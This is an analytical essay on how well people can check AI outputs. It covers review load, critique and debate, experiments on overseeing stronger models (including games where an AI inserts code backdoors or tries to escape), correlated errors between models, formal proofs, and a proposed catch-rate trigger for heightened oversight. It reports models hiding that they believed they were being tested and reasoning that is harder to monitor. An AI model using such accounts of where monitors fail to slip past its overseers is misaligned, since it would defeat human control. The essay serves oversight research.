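The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so their number must have grown about ninefold. Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise.

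The revert rate can stay flat while review gets worse, because developers revert a change only after they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo it instead of fixing it. Suppose that 4% of accepted changes are faulty and developers revert half of those, so the revert rate is 2%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% and developers, now busier and less familiar with the code, revert only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 2%, but the share of accepted changes that are faulty and remain in the code has tripled from 2% to 6%.

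The rate could also stay flat because the AI writes better code than people did, because automated review is as good as human review, or because human review never caught much. He and colleagues add that developers may use AI mainly for safer changes, and that reverts miss some defects, outages and maintenance problems. They regard their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but not as proof that quality held up. A planted-error test before and after the change would have been much more informative about the reviewers.

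Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be under pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers, and 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got faster approval than core members did. At He's company, by contrast, AI-written changes were as likely as others to be reviewed by a person, and they spent about 20% longer in review.

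### A high score with easy checking, a low score with hard checking

How hard an output is to check depends mostly on the task and the reviewer. Although Claude Fable 5 has an ECI of 162.5, anyone who knows calculus can verify the Jacobian counterexample. Reviewers can similarly check an exploit by seeing whether it breaks into the test system.

Wen and colleagues' reviewers judged models with only seven billion parameters. LLaMA-7B, an earlier model of about the same size, has an ECI of 96, far below any proposed cutoff for heightened review. But reviewers who had three minutes and a long story were wrong about half the time. The physicians in Pakistan had trouble with planted errors in advice from GPT-4o, which METR uses as one of its references for safe levels of capability.

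As AI models become more capable, their outputs can become easier or harder to check. A more capable model may explain its answer more clearly or supply a short test of it, but its errors may also be so rare and subtle that people stop looking for them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer to AI more often when its output is harder to verify independently, which is when their own judgment is most needed.

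A company could set a separate cutoff for how well people can check outputs, such as requiring its reviewers to catch at least 90% of planted faults when given two hours per output. The test would need at least 29 planted faults, all of them caught, to rule out a true catch rate below 90% with 95% confidence, because reviewers with a 90% catch rate have a 4.7% chance of catching all 29. The result would apply only to the kind of output tested, with those reviewers and that time limit.

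## Checking with AI assistance and with formal proof

Reviewers who catch too few faults on their own may catch more if an AI assistant points out possible faults for them to judge. In mathematics and some software, a formal proof can spare them most of the checking, because a simple program verifies every step.

### Critique and debate

Critique has three steps:

1. A model produces an output, such as a program.
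2. A critic, usually another AI model, lists possible faults and where to find them.
3. The reviewer checks each objection, then accepts or rejects the output.

Having an AI critic point out possible faults works when a fault is easier to confirm than to find. A reviewer might take hours to discover that a program crashes on empty files, but only a minute to confirm it once the critic suggests trying one. Critics also raise false objections, which can lead reviewers to reject sound outputs.

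In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second model can rebut the first. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical version, in which two models defend opposite answers to a question for three rounds, and each can read everything argued so far. A judge who hasn't seen the source text reads the transcript and picks a winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when a capable opponent is looking for flaws.

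To test this, experimenters have to record what the judges believed beforehand, because a judge who already knew the answer can't show whether debate helps. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded these beliefs for questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debates and 57.6% afterwards, while weaker AI models acting as judges did not improve. On related subtopics, human accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

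Judges who were highly confident after a debate were more reliable, so a company could have a specialist review the verdicts that judges were less sure of. Even so, judges who are wrong more than 40% of the time are a weak safeguard.

The evidence on AI judges is mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found debate useful for a different purpose, scoring a stronger model's answers during training. In that setup, the judge sees the problem, the proposed answer and a critic's argument about it.

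### Overseeing a stronger model

Engels and colleagues measured how oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. They had AI models play four games in which an opponent tries to get past an overseer. Each model received one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. As in chess, the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

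chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(opponent − overseer) / 400</sup>)

The researchers compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. A model rated 400 points below another would win about 9% of the votes between them. The table gives the estimated success rate of oversight when the models' general ratings differ by 400 points.

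| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, as one of five villagers, which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that the opponent inserted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge who picked sides at random would be right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. All four rates fall further as the gap widens.

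Debate had one encouraging result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from general ability than overseers did because stronger models produced more backdoors that worked, though the backdoors were no better hidden.

The success rates in the table already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one. Suppose an overseer has a 200-point advantage in some game over an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to either player's rating. If the opponent has 500 more points of general ability, it leads by 300 points and the overseer wins 15% of the time.

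With an intermediate model halfway between the overseer and the opponent, the opponent leads by only 50 points at each of two steps. The overseer wins each step 43% of the time and both steps 18% of the time. With three steps, it would win each 55% of the time and all three 16% of the time. Nesting therefore helps a little here, but too many steps lower the overall success rate.

These experiments are simplified. The researchers told models to deceive instead of training them to, and people would often have found the backdoors obvious. The overseers were all AI models, and human judges may gain more from debate than they did. The results are more useful for comparing kinds of oversight than for predicting how often a company's reviewers would fail.

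### Assistants with the same blind spots

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a protocol in which two expert models work together to find the correct answer instead of defending fixed sides. The experiments included only questions on which the two models initially disagreed. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out questions on which both models give the same wrong answer, where a reviewer would see two experts agree and get no warning of the error.

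An AI assistant increases the number of faults caught only by finding ones that the reviewer would have missed. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60 of 100 faults, an assistant catches 75, and the reviewer accepts every correct objection. If their misses are unrelated, the assistant catches three-quarters of the 40 faults that the reviewer missed, and together they catch 90. If all 25 of the assistant's misses are among those 40, together they catch only 75, the same number as the assistant alone.

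Different AI models make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that their mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models that share a developer or base architecture. An assistant from another company is therefore a better choice, although two very accurate models may make the same mistakes whoever developed them.

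*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured how much the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini overlapped on 568 forecasting questions. Their average correlation was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. If three forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8%, compared with 32% at a correlation of 0.2. Some of the overlap is unavoidable in forecasting, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

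The overlap was much smaller when models judged whether fixed claims were true. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studied 15 open-weight models and found a correlation of 0.25 between their errors. The correlation may be higher when one model judges another's writing, which is closer to what an assistant does. The paper also tested probes, which read a model's internal activity instead of its answer. Probes reduced the share of false claims on which two models wrongly agreed from 13.3% to 9.1%, but this was because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated (0.28).

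Even a modest correlation between two checkers' misses makes the second checker less useful. If each misses 20 of 100 faults and their misses are unrelated, about 4 faults get past both. That number rises to about 8 at a correlation of 0.25 and 16 at 0.77. A test of an assistant should therefore include faults that the supervised model made itself and failed to notice, because a specialist may plant faults that any AI model would find.

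### A small program that checks every step

Formal proof avoids the problem of shared errors because the final check doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. It works like this:

1. Someone writes the claim in a formal language such as Lean, in which every term has an exact definition.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof in the same language.
3. A small program called the kernel checks each step against a short list of logical rules. For example, it accepts "B" if the proof has already established "A" and "if A, then B".

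The kernel rejects a proof if any step breaks the rules, no matter who wrote the proof, how long it is or how many attempts failed before it. Reviewers have to trust the kernel, the basic assumptions and the formal statement of the claim, but they don't have to follow the argument. By contrast, according to Aarhus University, human experts must check the proofs that other AI systems write in ordinary language.

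AI has made this kind of proof much cheaper. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Later, a basic agent that alternated between writing proofs and having Lean check them solved the same nine, although it cost more on the hardest ones.

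Larger proofs need more organization. According to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, AI agents have formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but early attempts failed because the agents lost track of their progress and duplicated work. A shared map of the dependencies between statements solved the problem. Since Lean checks how the pieces fit together, no agent or person has to keep the whole proof in mind.

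On December 2, 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about class groups. A class group measures how far a number system is from having unique factorization into primes. The theorem states that, across the number systems made by adding the square root of a negative number to the fractions, the class group has an average of two elements whose fifth power is the identity. A team of AI agents developed the proof under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and Lean checked the main theorems.

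A mathematician who wants to use this result doesn't have to read the proof, but somebody has to check that the formal statement defines the class group correctly, covers the right number systems and takes the average over them in the right order. The Lean code was not yet public on December 3, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, so outsiders couldn't compare the formal statements with those in the papers.

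### Proofs about software

The same method works for programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. Such work used to be slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

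The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. A proof can cover every possible input, while such tests can cover only a tiny fraction, since even a 100-byte input can take about 10<sup>241</sup> values. Claude's proofs are also about the compiled code that the machine runs, so nobody has to assume that the compiler translated the source code correctly.

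Claude's proofs total 180 million lines according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and a billion according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). No team of reviewers could read even 180 million lines, but they can read the list of properties that Claude proved. These properties are quite narrow. For example, one is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A library that returned the wrong answer without a memory error would also satisfy that property.

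### Judging the formal statement

A formal proof can be correct and still prove the wrong thing. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

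Such mistakes are common even among specialists. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for writing programs with proofs in Lean. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, although the benchmark's creators had accepted every one. People can disagree about what a task description means, but if even half of these objections are right, about a quarter of the specifications were wrong.

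The audit also shows that AI can help with this part of the work. The Decoder reports that the agents in Chaudhuri's study were good at catching flawed formalizations in the mathematical literature. The critics again raise the problem of shared errors, since an AI that misunderstood the task when writing a specification may make the same mistake when checking it.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hardest part of verification becomes choosing the specification, the assumptions and the model of the program. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in this being difficult, but the CLEVER audit supports their claim. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a piece of software into formal language and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of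 short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a very good way to find bugs, but it didn't establish that the software was correct.

Researchers can test how well people judge specifications much as they test other reviewers, by removing a necessary condition, as in the sorting example, and seeing who notices. Reviewers can also try the specification on programs they know to be wrong. If it accepts the program that returns an empty list, it is missing a condition.

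For many outputs, nobody can write a suitable formal statement. A proof can't establish that a medical recommendation suits a patient or that a research plan is worth the money, so companies will still need human reviewers for much of what AI produces.

### Evidence from inside the model

Reviewers may also be able to use a model's internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one model to put another's internal activity into words and a second model to reconstruct the activity from that description. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. However, a description can be false even when the reconstruction is good. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that such tools now support monitors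 Anthropic uses in practice but aren't reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

### A trigger based on checkability

A company could use these measurements to set a limit on the share of outputs that contain serious faults and get past its reviewers:

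share of faults that pass = fault rate × (1 − catch rate)

If 5% of outputs have serious faults and reviewers with AI assistance catch 90% of those outputs, they miss 0.5% of all outputs. If they catch only 60%, they miss 2%. If the limit on missed faulty outputs is 1% of all outputs, a catch rate below 80% triggers heightened oversight. The pair in the earlier example would trigger it, since they caught only 75 of 100 faults because their blind spots overlapped.

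The required catch rate depends heavily on how often the model makes serious mistakes.

| Outputs with serious faults | Lowest catch rate that meets a 1% limit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 95% |

A more reliable model can still cross the limit. Suppose a new model reduces the fault rate from 5% to 2%, but its remaining faults are so subtle that the catch rate falls from 90% to 40%. The share of outputs with an uncaught fault then rises from 0.5% to 1.2%, an increase that a test of the model's accuracy alone would not show.

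The limit should depend on what a fault could do. If 0.5% of outputs are faulty and pass the check, then after 139 outputs at least one faulty output is more likely than not to have passed. At 2%, the same is true after 35 outputs. These rates may be tolerable if somebody can repair the faults later. If a single fault could cause a disaster, a 1% limit is far too loose, and the company should require a formal proof where possible and otherwise not rely on the output. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American standard that requires a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage to be less than 1 in 10,000 per year.

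When the trigger is reached, the company could give reviewers more time, add a different assistant, or reduce the number of outputs until reviewers can keep up, and then repeat the test. One advantage over a capability threshold is that reviewers can get back above the required catch rate without the company weakening the model.

### Estimating the fault rate

The catch rate can be estimated from planted-error tests if the planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones. Even 100 planted faults may be too few to show that the true rate is above 80%. If reviewers catch 85 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 91%. At the same catch rate, it would take about 250 planted faults to put the whole interval above 80%.

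The fault rate is harder to measure because nobody knows where the real faults are. The most direct method is to pick outputs at random and give experts as much time as they need to examine them. If they find serious faults in 20 of 400 outputs, the estimate is 5%, with an interval from about 3.3% to 7.6%. For a limit of 1%, the required catch rate would then be between about 70% and 87%. The experts will also miss some faults. If they find only four out of five, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate of 6.25%.

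A company can avoid estimating the two rates separately by having experts examine a random sample of outputs that its reviewers have already approved. If the experts find no serious faults in 299 outputs, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approved outputs are seriously faulty, assuming the experts missed none. This test is demanding, because even if only 0.5% were faulty, half the limit, a sample of 299 would contain at least one fault 78% of the time. A larger sample that allows for a few faults would be less likely to fail a company that meets the limit.

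Comparing two AI checkers would be much cheaper, but it can give false confidence. In the earlier example, two checkers each caught 80 of 100 faults, and their misses had a correlation of 0.77. Together they would find 84 faults, 76 of them found by both. Estimating the total from this overlap would give 80 × 80 / 76, or about 84, suggesting that almost no faults remained when 16 did. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* notes that measuring shared errors typically requires knowing the right answers, which are missing where oversight matters most. Some slow, expensive checking by people therefore seems unavoidable.

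Whoever runs these tests can manipulate them. A company could plant obvious faults, define "serious" narrowly, or give its reviewers more time in the test than they get in their normal work. An outside group should choose the faults and the sample, and the reviewers shouldn't know which outputs are part of the test.

### Steps toward adoption

None of the company policies and government rules described earlier sets a minimum catch rate for reviewers. OpenAI partly approaches this by testing whether its models can evade monitors, but the result doesn't determine whether a model counts as High or Critical.

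The nearest official concept is monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. This includes catching both mistakes and unauthorized actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties behind it in pre-release tests and finds many of them weakening, some faster than expected. An institute can therefore measure something like checkability for each new model, but to use it as a trigger, someone would have to choose a minimum and decide what happens when a model falls below it.

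*Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) also lends some support to the principle, arguing that AI capabilities can't advance at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize the systems. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would go further, since a failed audit would pause any release that depended on the work. Falling below a minimum catch rate could trigger the same pause. A company could start with one kind of output, such as changes to its own security code, for which it already has reviewers and can plant realistic faults.
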